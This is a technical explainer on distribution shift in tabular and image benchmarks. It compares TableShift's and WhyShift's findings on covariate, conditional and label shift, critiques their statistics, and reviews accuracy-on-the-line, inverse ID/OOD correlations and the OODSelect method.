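This value is large only for inputs that are common in both environments. In the example, it is 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.16 for both age groups, so the shared distribution is half younger and half older people.

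Let r_P(x) be the model's error rate for people with inputs x in the source, and r_Q(x) its error rate for people with the same inputs in the target. The gap is then the sum of three differences between averages:

- **Covariate shift, from source to shared inputs:** E_s[r_P] − E_p[r_P] = 15 − 12 = 3 points
- **Conditional shift:** E_s[r_Q] − E_s[r_P] = 22.5 − 15 = 7.5 points
- **Covariate shift, from shared to target inputs:** E_q[r_Q] − E_s[r_Q] = 27 − 22.5 = 4.5 points

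Covariate shift and conditional shift therefore each account for 7.5 of the 15 points.

Real tables have too many inputs to count every combination, so Liu and colleagues estimate the shared distribution with a classifier. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the prediction model on source rows and record its errors on unseen source rows and on target rows.
2. Pool the source and target rows, and train a second model to predict from the inputs which environment a row comes from. WhyShift uses XGBoost. Let π(x) be the predicted probability that a row with inputs x comes from the target, and α the share of pooled rows that do.
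3. Weight each source row by π / ((1 − α)π + α(1 − π)) and each target row by (1 − π) / ((1 − α)π + α(1 − π)).
4. Average the prediction model's errors with these weights. The weighted source rows estimate E_s[r_P], and the weighted target rows estimate E_s[r_Q].
5. Subtract to get the three differences.

Rows get more weight the more they resemble rows from the other environment. If both environments have the same number of rows, the weights are proportional to π for source rows and 1 − π for target rows. In the example, π is 0.2 for younger people and 0.8 for older people. Of every 100 source rows, 80 are for younger people and 20 are for older people, and each group has a total weight of 16.

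The classifier in step 2 needs only inputs, but the full decomposition also needs outcomes from the target. It can therefore explain a measured drop in performance, but can't predict one for a hospital that has supplied no outcomes.

### What the decomposition can't identify

Where the environments don't overlap, there are no data for comparing p(y|x). Suppose the target also contains retired people and the source contains none. They get zero weight in the shared distribution, so their errors enter only the final difference, which DISDE counts as covariate shift. The model may do badly on them because it has to extrapolate, or because p(y|x) is different for them. It's impossible to tell which from the source data, so a large covariate part doesn't show that the source's p(y|x) still holds for everyone in the target.

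Splitting environments at a threshold on one variable, as TableShift's HELOC task does with the risk estimate, may leave no overlap between them. If the risk estimate stays among the inputs, s(x) is zero everywhere and the decomposition is undefined.

Weak overlap makes the estimate imprecise. The standard formula for the effective number of rows under weights w_i is (Σw_i)² / Σw_i². With the 80/20 age mix in the example, 10,000 source rows are worth about 6,400. If the source were 99% younger people and the target were split evenly between younger and older people, those rows would be worth about 400, because half of the total weight would fall on 100 older people.

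The result also depends on the classifier that separates the environments. If it learns nothing, every row gets the same weight, the two covariate terms become zero, and the method attributes the whole gap to conditional shift. A builder can check for this by comparing the weighted source inputs with the weighted target inputs, which should be similar.

The choice of shared distribution also affects the split. In the example, the conditional part is 7.5 points (50% of the gap) on the shared distribution, but it would be 6 points (40%) with the source's age mix and 9 points (60%) with the target's. Liu and colleagues mention two other shared distributions, one proportional to the smaller of p and q, and one that keeps only inputs about equally likely in both environments. They cite the developers' observation that the choice rarely changes the qualitative conclusion, but it could still determine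 whether a share near 50% is above or below half.

The conditional part measures the change in a model's error, not the change in p(y|x). If a group's risk rises from 10% to 40%, the best yes-or-no prediction is still "no", but its error rate rises by 30 percentage points. DISDE counts this as conditional shift, although retraining on the target wouldn't improve accuracy. Increases and decreases in error can also cancel, so a conditional part of zero doesn't prove that p(y|x) stayed the same.

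### Income prediction in US census data

Both tabular suites include an income prediction task that uses data from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Gardner and colleagues predict whether someone earns at least $56,000, while Liu and colleagues set the threshold at $50,000, so the gaps below aren't exactly comparable.

| Training data | Test data | Income threshold | Above threshold, ID / OOD (%) | Shift gap (points) | Share due to conditional shift |
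|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine US regions (TableShift) | New England | $56,000 | 32.1 / 39.8 | 1.25 | Not estimated |
| California (WhyShift) | Puerto Rico | $50,000 | 41.1 / 10.6 | 10.3 | 89% |
| California (WhyShift) | South Dakota | $50,000 | 41.1 / 27.0 | 9.9 | 65% |
| Mostly younger Californians (WhyShift) | Mostly older Californians | $50,000 | Not given | 11.2 | 0% |

TableShift's result alone is limited evidence that income models generalize well across the United States. TableShift trains on 1.26 million rows from nine regions, including Puerto Rico, and tests on a mainland region that likely resembles some of them. WhyShift, by contrast, trains on a single state and tests on a place with a very different economy.

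In the preprint, Liu and colleagues report that the accuracy of their best XGBoost model fell from 81.7% in California to 71.4% in Puerto Rico. The chart in the conference version shows 81.4% and 71.8%, although its caption still gives a drop of 10.3 points. Conditional shift accounts for about 9.2 of those points.

The gap understates how badly the model did. In the Puerto Rican data, 89.4% of people earn less than $50,000, so predicting a low income for everyone would be about 18 points more accurate than using the Californian model. A good local model should do at least as well, so the loss against a local model, L − OOD, is at least 18 points. The gap is smaller only because income is easier to predict in Puerto Rico.

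Liu and colleagues created the split between younger and older Californians artificially, by sampling the data with a boundary at age 25. The younger group makes up 80% of the source and 20% of the target. Age is one of the inputs, so this sampling changes p(x) but leaves p(y|x) the same. The estimate of 0% is therefore correct, which supports the method. The split also shows that covariate shift alone can reduce accuracy as much as a move to Puerto Rico does.

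### A missing column can look like a changed relationship

To find out which people the shift from California to Puerto Rico affected most, Liu and colleagues trained an income model on each place's data, weighting both datasets towards their shared distribution. They fitted a small decision tree to predict how much the two models disagreed about each person. With XGBoost models, the disagreement was large for college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law or education.

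These jobs usually require communication, and Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking, so the researchers suspected that language mattered. The benchmark's nine inputs didn't include English ability, but the original survey had recorded it. After they added it, the accuracy gap fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points, with 81.8% accuracy in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico, according to the preprint.

If the table omits English ability, two people with identical recorded inputs could have different chances of a high income because only one spoke English well. The proportion of people who speak English well differs between California and Puerto Rico, so p(y|x) differs too. Adding English ability to the table turns part of that difference into covariate shift, and the model can learn from Californians with limited English. Whether a benchmark has conditional shift therefore depends on its columns as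 well as its environments.

The improvement doesn't prove that English ability causes the income difference, since English ability may stand in for education abroad, migration history or other unrecorded variables. Although the remaining gap is small, the model's 79.7% accuracy in Puerto Rico is still almost 10 points below the accuracy of predicting a low income for everyone. Adding English ability brought no significant improvement for South Dakota, so a column that explains the shift to one place may not explain the shift to another.

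The disagreement tree can also guide data collection. Liu and colleagues added 250 Puerto Rican rows to the Californian training data, drawn either at random or only from the group in which the income models disagreed. Rows from that group raised accuracy in Puerto Rico more than random rows did for the five types of model they tested. They used a random forest to find the group because XGBoost and LightGBM overfitted with so few target rows. They describe the whole case study as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis.

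### How often WhyShift finds conditional shift

WhyShift has five datasets, three from the census survey and two about traffic. It measures how far a model falls short in a new place by its relative regret:

relative regret = (target error of the source model / lowest target error for that type of model) − 1

A regret of zero means that training on the target wouldn't have helped. For a model trained on California and tested on Puerto Rico, regret is at least 170%, because the model's error is 28.6% and predicting a low income for everyone has an error of 10.6%. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found small regrets when they divided five commonly used tabular datasets, including the same census income data, by race and sex, training on the largest group and testing on the smallest. They therefore divided most of their data by place or time.

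They applied DISDE to the best XGBoost model in each of seven main settings. The last column is the gap multiplied by the share they report.

| Task | Source → target | Shift gap (points) | Conditional share | Conditional part (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 13.0 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 10.2 |
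| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 16.1 |
| Income of $50,000 or more | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0 |
| Income of $50,000 or more | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 9.2 |
| Moved home in the past year | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 6.8 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.8 |

Liu and colleagues picked one target per setting to cover a wide range of conditional shifts, so the table can't be used to judge how common such shifts are. To measure that, they considered all the targets and kept the source–target pairs with a drop of more than 8 points. Conditional shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. The paper's introduction says that 80% of drops are due mainly to conditional shift, but doesn't give a precise criterion.

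The main text gives 169 as the number of pairs with such drops, but this appears to be the count before filtering. The appendix lists 50 target states for each of three census tasks, 13 states for accidents, three cities for taxis and three later years for insurance, which add up to 169. That total includes the New York pair, which had a drop of only 6.4 points. Also, no whole number of pairs out of 169 rounds to 87.2%. Both percentages would fit 47 pairs (41 above the lower threshold and 33 above the higher one), or 94 or 141 pairs in the same proportions.

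The pairs also aren't independent, because each setting has only one source. All the income pairs test a model trained in California, and the other two state-by-state census tasks also use one source state each. An unusual source state could therefore affect up to 50 results. The finding is good evidence that conditional shift causes most large performance drops in these datasets, but weaker evidence about other tabular data, especially medical data, which WhyShift doesn't include.

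### Why TableShift points to label shift instead

Gardner and colleagues reached a different conclusion using their 15 tasks. They measured label shift as the squared difference between the shares of positive outcomes in the ID and OOD test data. This measure correlated with the size of the shift gap at about 0.7, while their measures of covariate and conditional shift had no clear relation to the gap.

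The correlation is less precise than it looks, because Gardner and colleagues plotted up to 19 models for each task but label shift takes only one value per task. With 15 independent tasks, a 95% confidence interval around 0.7 runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. Most of the correlation also comes from the four tasks with the largest label shifts: Public Health Insurance, HELOC, ASSISTments and College Scorecard. Over all 15 tasks, the tuned tree models' gaps have a correlation of 0.73 with the plain difference in outcome rates, but without those four it is only about 0.2.

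Gardner and colleagues also report that ID accuracy and label shift together explain 99% of the variance in OOD accuracy. Their results don't support a fit that close. CatBoost lost 36 points of accuracy on ASSISTments, where the label shift measure is 0.067, but only 12 on Public Health Insurance, where it is 0.170. The same regression on CatBoost's published accuracies for the 15 tasks gives an R² of about 0.74. The 99% figure probably measures variation around zero instead of around the average accuracy, as some software does for regressions without an intercept. When accuracies are far from zero, this makes almost any fit look excellent.

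Their measure of conditional shift can't detect a pure change in p(y|x) because it doesn't use target outcomes. For each task, they trained a neural network on the source, passed the source and target inputs through it, and compared the means and covariances of its internal activations. If two hospitals had identical patients but opposite outcomes, the measure would be zero. It measures how the network's representation of the inputs changed, which is a form of covariate shift.

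TableShift reports a correlation of 0.99 between its measures of conditional shift and covariate shift, and takes this as tentative evidence that covariate shift drives much of the remaining gap. But the two intensive care tasks, taken from a Boston hospital's records, have values above 40 billion on both measures, while no other task exceeds 14 million on either. The correlation therefore comes almost entirely from these two tasks, which also dominate any comparison with the gap. As a result, TableShift finding no relation between the gap and conditional shift is very weak evidence against WhyShift's finding. Machlanski and colleagues did find strong conditional shift in TableShift's income data.

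The two studies also divide the joint distribution differently, so their conclusions can both be true. DISDE has no category for label shift. If older people earn more, for example, changing the age mix changes the share of high earners, so the same split counts as covariate shift under DISDE and also raises TableShift's label shift measure. A pure label shift usually changes both p(x) and p(y|x), so DISDE would divide its effect between covariate and conditional shift.

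California to Puerto Rico has both a large conditional shift and a large label shift. TableShift's measure of label shift would be 0.093 for this pair, almost as high as HELOC's 0.098. For California to South Dakota it would be only 0.020, yet accuracy dropped by nearly as much, 9.9 points. Label shift alone can't plausibly explain the Puerto Rican drop, because the model would have to identify essentially every high earner in California to lose that much accuracy only from high earners becoming rarer.

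The direction of the label shift also differs. In all 15 TableShift tasks, the shift lowers accuracy for a model that leans towards the majority outcome, which helps produce the correlation. The majority outcome is more common in Puerto Rico than in California, so a model that always predicted it would be 30.5 points more accurate in Puerto Rico. A suite with label shifts in both directions could show a much weaker correlation between the size of the label shift and the gap.

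WhyShift and TableShift both select for performance drops, but WhyShift's percentages cover only pairs that lost more than 8 points, while 11 of TableShift's 15 tasks have smaller gaps than that for tree models. Conditional shift may cause most large drops and a smaller share of modest ones. The two census settings with the smallest gaps in WhyShift's table don't show whether this is true, because conditional shift accounts for 82% of the gap in one and 13% in the other.

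Neither study applied the other's measure to its own tasks. Running DISDE on the TableShift tasks with overlapping environments, and comparing WhyShift's performance drops with its changes in outcome rates, would separate the effect of the measure from that of the data.

### Summarizing a shift as one distance

A recent approach tries to estimate how severe a shift is without dividing it into types. In *TABMF*, Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026) turned the tabular foundation models TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.5 into encoders that represent a whole labelled dataset as one vector. They took two random samples of rows and columns from each of many synthetic datasets, and trained the encoders further to place samples from the same dataset close together and samples from different datasets far apart.

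They then encoded up to 8,192 ID and 8,192 OOD test rows from each of nine TableShift tasks and measured the distance between the two vectors. They ranked the tasks by this distance and by the average accuracy drop of TableShift's models. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.933 for the TabICLv2 version and 0.917 for the TabPFN-2.5 version. It was 0.850 for the original TabICLv2, without the extra training, and 0.733 for a standard set of dataset statistics.

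A correlation of 0.933 over nine tasks is very unlikely to arise by chance, but nine tasks are too few to rank the encoders. Swapping two tasks with neighbouring ranks can change the correlation by 0.017, the full difference between the two new encoders. An approximate 95% interval around 0.933 runs from 0.7 to 0.99 and includes the result for the original TabICLv2. Kamel and colleagues decline to treat the order as evidence that one encoder is better than another.

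Ranking the same nine tasks by the difference in outcome rates between the ID and OOD data, a much simpler measure, gives the same correlation of 0.933 with the average accuracy drops. The encoders receive the outcomes along with the inputs, so their distances may partly reflect this difference. The nine tasks leave out Public Health Insurance, which has the largest change in outcome rate in TableShift but only the third-largest tree gap. Including it would better test whether the distances contain information beyond label shift.

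Like DISDE, the encoder needs outcomes from the new environment, and a hospital that has them can measure its model's accuracy directly. The distance could still help a benchmark builder compare many candidate splits without training a full set of models on each. However, a builder who kept only the most distant splits would again be selecting for large gaps.

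## Reading the relation between ID and OOD accuracy

A benchmark that tests many models in both the old and new environments can also show how ID and OOD accuracy are related. If models with higher ID accuracy reliably have higher OOD accuracy, a hospital can choose a model for another site using only its own data. If the relation is weak or reversed, that choice may be bad, and the hospital can't tell without outcomes from the new site.

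### A plot with one point per model

Researchers usually plot each trained model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. A model on the diagonal has a shift gap of zero, and a model below it loses accuracy in the new environment. When the points lie close to a rising straight line, researchers call the pattern "accuracy on the line". The line usually runs below the diagonal, so OOD accuracy can be predictable and still be much lower than ID accuracy.

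Older theory constrains OOD accuracy much more loosely. It bounds the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by a distance between the two distributions, such as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If that distance is 0.2, a model with 90% ID accuracy could have any OOD accuracy from 70% to 100%.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plots accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the step from 84% to 97.7% is as long as the step from 50% to 84%. The points fit a straight line much better on this scale than on ordinary axes, which stop at 100%.

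The scale also shows why comparing shift gaps can mislead. On a line through the origin with a slope of 0.7, models with ID accuracies of 60%, 80%, 90% and 99% have OOD accuracies of about 57%, 72%, 82% and 95%. The gap grows from 3 points to more than 8 and then shrinks to 4, although all four models follow the same trend. Researchers therefore often measure effective robustness, which is how far a model lies above the line formed by ordinary models.

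### Where the line held and where it didn't

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. The table gives R², the share of the variation in probit-scaled OOD accuracy that the line explains. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

| Training data and test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, then new photographs collected the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
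| ImageNet, then new photographs collected the same way (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, then the same categories from another source (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, then later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, then new cameras (pretrained models) | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, then new cameras (models trained from scratch) | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it as little as 1% of the training images moved it along the line but not off it. Models pretrained on ImageNet fell on the same line as the other models for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but on a separate line for the wildlife photographs.

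Miller and colleagues also tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 without training them on CIFAR-10. Nothing in these models' training favoured either test set. They came closer to the diagonal than the models trained on CIFAR-10 but stayed below it. Part of the usual gap therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, and the rest from the CIFAR-10.2 images being harder.

The linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy did not hold on Camelyon17, the tissue-slide dataset in WILDS. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. Images from the same slide or hospital resemble each other, so the test set may contain far fewer independent examples than images. When Miller and colleagues imitated this in CIFAR-10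 by filling the test set with near-copies of a few images, OOD accuracy varied much more.

A simple model explains why a line might appear. Suppose the outcome y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the d inputs follow a normal distribution with mean μy and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length one, has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ), so its probit accuracy is just θ·μ/σ. In the new environment, the mean changes to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and the standard deviation changes to γσ. Then

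Φ⁻¹(OOD) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID) + (β/γσ) θ·Δ

The first term is a line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second is the scatter around that line. For a random direction, θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.01 with 10,000 inputs but 0.25 with 16. The argument therefore gives much less reason to expect a tight line in a small table than in images.

The argument also assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the models. If someone chooses Δ after seeing the models, the line can disappear. TableShift did a milder version of this by keeping the splits on which tuned tree models lost accuracy.

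### Pooling tasks can create a line

Gardner and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between ID and OOD accuracy in TableShift. That figure pools tasks of very different difficulty, which can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose a benchmark tests two models on each of three tasks:

| Task | Model | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | A | 58 | 57 |
| Hard | B | 62 | 53 |
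| Medium | A | 73 | 72 |
| Medium | B | 77 | 68 |
| Easy | A | 88 | 87 |
| Easy | B | 92 | 83 |

The six points have a correlation of 0.95. But in all three tasks, model B is 4 percentage points better ID and 4 percentage points worse OOD, so choosing by ID accuracy would always select the model that is worse OOD. The correlation is high because an easy task is easy in both environments. Subtracting each task's average from its accuracies removes this effect and changes the correlation to −1.

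Pooling tasks can also obscure a linear relation that holds within each one. If two tasks each have a perfect line, but one has a gap of 2 percentage points and the other a gap of 35, the combined results scatter widely. TableShift's 0.81 could therefore be higher or lower than the typical correlation within a task.

Averaging each method over the same tasks also removes differences in task difficulty. Gardner and colleagues report the results needed for this on the nine tasks that include domain generalization methods. Across the eight methods compared earlier, average ID and OOD accuracies correlate at 0.99, or at 0.97 without the two weakest methods, IRM and V-REx. Methods that did better ID in TableShift thus generally did better OOD, although averages can hide individual tasks where the order reverses.

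### The relation within single pairs of environments

WhyShift avoids the pooling problem by making a separate plot for each source-target pair. Liu and colleagues ran 22 algorithms with 200 settings each and fitted a line to the resulting models. The last column repeats the share of the accuracy drop that they attribute to conditional shift.

| Task | Source → target | R² | Conditional share |
|---|---|---|---|
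| Income | Younger → older Californians | 0.841 | 0% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 0.749 | 13% |
| Taxi ride length | New York City → Bogotá | 0.511 | 100% |
| Income | California → South Dakota | 0.501 | 65% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 0.379 | 62% |
| Moved home | Mississippi → Hawaii | 0.371 | 82% |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 0.191 | 89% |
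| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 0.038 | 60% |

TableShift's pooled correlation of 0.81 is equivalent to an R² of 0.66, which is higher than six of these eight values. For traffic accidents, a model's accuracy in California is almost no help in predicting its accuracy in Oregon.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the linear relation fails under strong conditional shift, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. The two pairs with little conditional shift have the tightest linear fits, but one is the artificial age split. Among the six pairs with a conditional share of 60% or more, a larger share doesn't go with a weaker fit. The taxi data have the largest share and the highest R² of the six, while the accident data have the smallest share and the lowest R².

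R² also depends on which models are in the plot. Suppose OOD accuracy equals ID accuracy minus a constant, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 2 points. R² is then 0.96 if the models' ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.20 if their standard deviation is 1 point. A plot with many badly tuned models can therefore have a high R² even though ID accuracy is little help in choosing among the few good ones.

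A user choosing one model needs a more direct number, the OOD accuracy lost by picking the model with the best ID accuracy instead of the one with the best OOD accuracy. DomainBed comes close to reporting this. Choosing ERM's settings on the training environments instead of the test environment lowered its OOD accuracy by 1.9 points.

### When better ID models do worse

Colored MNIST, where the colour model scores 85% ID and 10% OOD and the shape model 75% on both, shows how a line can slope downwards. If a model follows colour on a randomly chosen share w of the images and shape on the rest, then in percentage points

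ID = 75 + 10w

OOD = 75 − 65w

Among models that differ only in w, every point of ID accuracy gained costs 6.5 points of OOD accuracy.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for the same pattern in natural data. They started with ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, using ten more seeds and stopping after one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They then trained another 24,000 last layers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features.

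For most of the ten networks, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. This trend was hard to see among the ordinary models because their ID accuracies covered a narrow range. It was obvious among the deliberately varied models, where OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy, peaked and then fell.

The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and combined all ten networks. The points then formed a vertical band, as in an earlier large study that had found no inverse relations. They pooled networks instead of tasks, but this hid the relation within each group just as effectively.

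They also tested five other datasets with ordinary training methods and no diversity penalty, and four showed an inverse relation to some extent. It was clearest in a dataset of research papers split by date and in one of bird photographs, where the birds' usual backgrounds change in the test data. In both, stopping training when ID accuracy was highest gave worse OOD performance than stopping at another point.

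Their guide to reading the plot has five patterns:

- **Rising line:** the shift is mild, and improving ID accuracy improves OOD accuracy too.
- **Vertical band:** models have similar ID accuracy but different OOD accuracy. The training data allow several solutions, and ID accuracy can't tell them apart.
- **Flat line at low OOD accuracy:** the shift is so severe that no model transfers.
- **No clear trend:** again the training data don't settle on one solution, and ID accuracy varies as well.
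- **Falling line:** the features that raise ID accuracy lower OOD accuracy.

A negative relation between ID and OOD accuracy matters most for benchmark design, because selecting models by ID accuracy then systematically discards the best OOD models. However, the results on Camelyon17 don't show how often this would substantially reduce the OOD accuracy a practitioner gets. The most striking results come from models trained to be unusual, and identifying the best OOD model requires OOD outcomes.

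Errors in the data can also reverse the relation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data together with nuisance features, meaning inputs that are irrelevant to the outcome, can be enough to make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. For example, a flexible model that fits wrongly recorded diagnoses exactly has to use irrelevant details that happen to single out those patients. Using these details may reduce accuracy only a little in the original hospital but a lot in one where their values are different. A builder who finds a falling line should therefore check label quality, since the line does not prove there is a spurious correlation.

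### Whether a shift can reveal a spurious correlation

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy on most benchmarks because the benchmarks contain the wrong kind of shift. On their reading, the rising line doesn't show that spurious correlations are rarely a problem. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well in the held-out environment. Ignoring the spurious correlations can't improve a model's score on such a benchmark.

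They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the main condition in words. The spurious correlation must reverse in the new environment, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

A small example shows how much a spurious correlation must weaken before a model that uses it does worse OOD than one that ignores it. Suppose a model predicts illness from a stable input and a spurious one, and half the patients are ill. In training, each input is normally distributed with a mean of +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones and a standard deviation of 1, and the two are independent within each group. The best model adds the inputs and has an ID accuracy of 92.1%. A model that uses only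 the stable input has an accuracy of 84.1% in every environment. If the spurious input's means change to +k and −k in a new environment, the first model's OOD accuracy is Φ((1 + k)/√2), which is below 84.1% when k is less than about 0.41.

| Spurious correlation in the new environment | Both inputs, OOD (%) | Stable input only, OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (k = 1) | 92.1 | 84.1 |
| Half as strong (k = 0.5) | 85.6 | 84.1 |
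| One fifth as strong (k = 0.2) | 80.2 | 84.1 |
| Gone (k = 0) | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| Reversed (k = −1) | 50.0 | 84.1 |

The stable model is more accurate only when k is below about 0.41. On a benchmark where the spurious correlation loses half its strength, the model that relies on it would still score higher, even though it loses 6.5 points and the stable model loses none. More noise in the spurious input has the same effect as a weaker signal. With k still at 1, the stable model is more accurate once that input's standard deviation exceeds 1.73.

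Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues proved that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold, then audited widely used OOD datasets and found that most still show the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, as well as Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, where the team found that spurious correlations are a concern for text too. They recommend not averaging results over datasets with and without the line, and giving priority to benchmarks without it. To find such benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change how inputs and outcomes are related.

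Stanford HAI gives a medical example of why the distinction matters. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well in any hospital where most of the X-rays come from treated patients, but it will miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Testing on ten more such hospitals would produce a reassuring linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy without revealing the problem.

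How the line relates to spurious correlations depends on the models as well as the data. If a set of Colored MNIST models all follow colour on half the images but differ in how accurately they classify by shape, from 55% to 75%, their ID accuracies range from 70% to 80% and their OOD accuracies from 32.5% to 42.5%. The points lie exactly on a rising line, even though every model relies heavily on a spurious correlation that reverses. The line falls only when the plotted models rely on colour to different degrees, which is why Teney and colleagues needed such a varied set.

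The lack of a linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy also doesn't show that a benchmark is well specified. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive that a harmful shift in spurious correlations removes the line, but noisy labels, a narrow range of models or a small test set can remove it too. A builder who keeps only the splits without a line may therefore end up with noisy ones.

The training environments matter too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. When colour and label were related in the usual direction there, accuracy in the worst environment stayed far from the median. When the relation was reversed, accuracy in the worst environment came much closer to the median, because training now included an example of the reversal. A benchmark meant to test for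 a spurious correlation therefore has to exclude from training every environment that breaks the correlation.

A suitable shift might also change how domain generalization methods compare with ERM, which they rarely beat on the standard suites. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested this by adding artificial correlations to clinical data and flipping them in the test environment. When the correlation was extreme, ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance, and the specialized methods did significantly better. But they were still far worse than an ERM model trained without the added correlation, and with weaker correlations their advantage was not significant. Better-specified benchmarks may reveal differences between methods without showing that any of them solves the problem.

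### Searching for examples that reverse the line

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for harmful shifts inside existing test sets. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a group of OOD examples on which better ID models do worse. The following invented case shows how an ordinary test set could contain such a group:

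| Model | ID accuracy (%) | Correct on images 1–6 | Correct on images 7–8 | OOD accuracy, all eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 4 | 1 | 62.5 |
| C | 90 | 6 | 0 | 75 |

Over all eight images, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is 1. Over images 7 and 8 alone, it is −1. OODSelect finds such images as follows:

1. Train N varied models on the ID data and measure each one's accuracy on unseen ID examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset.
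2. Run every model on all d OOD examples and record the results in a matrix Z, where Z_ij is 1 if model i classifies example j correctly and 0 otherwise.
3. Fix the number of examples to select, S. Let s_j be 1 if example j is selected and 0 otherwise. Model i's accuracy on the selection is then Σ_j Z_ij s_j / S.
4. Find the selection for which this accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy across models, with both on the probit scale.

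There are far too many possible selections to try them all. OODSelect therefore lets each s_j take any value between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimize

corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the selection) + λ(S − Σ_j s_j)²

The second term keeps the selection close to the chosen size.

A search this flexible could find a negative correlation in noise. Even if every model guessed at random, the models with low ID accuracy would do better on some images by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues use 60% of the models to find the selection of images, 20% to choose among versions of it and the last 20% to measure the correlation they report. A negative correlation that came from lucky guesses would not appear in that last group.

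They compare each selection with two others of the same size, one random and one made up of the examples that most models get wrong. The random selections keep the strong positive correlation of the full set, so having fewer examples doesn't explain the reversal. The hardest examples usually give correlations near zero, because a set that every model fails on can't be used to rank the models. This second control is weaker for chest X-rays, where the correlation falls as low as −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest images. The difference is clear at larger sizes, such as 50,000 images, where the correlation is 0.80 for the hardest X-rays and −0.83 for those OODSelect chose.

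For each dataset, the next table shows the largest selection with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Pearson's correlation measures how well the points fit a line, and Spearman's uses only the models' ranks, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Held-out data | Correlation, all examples | Size of selection (share of all) | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from one institution | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
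| Civil Comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, photographs from one collection | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, one wildlife camera site | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

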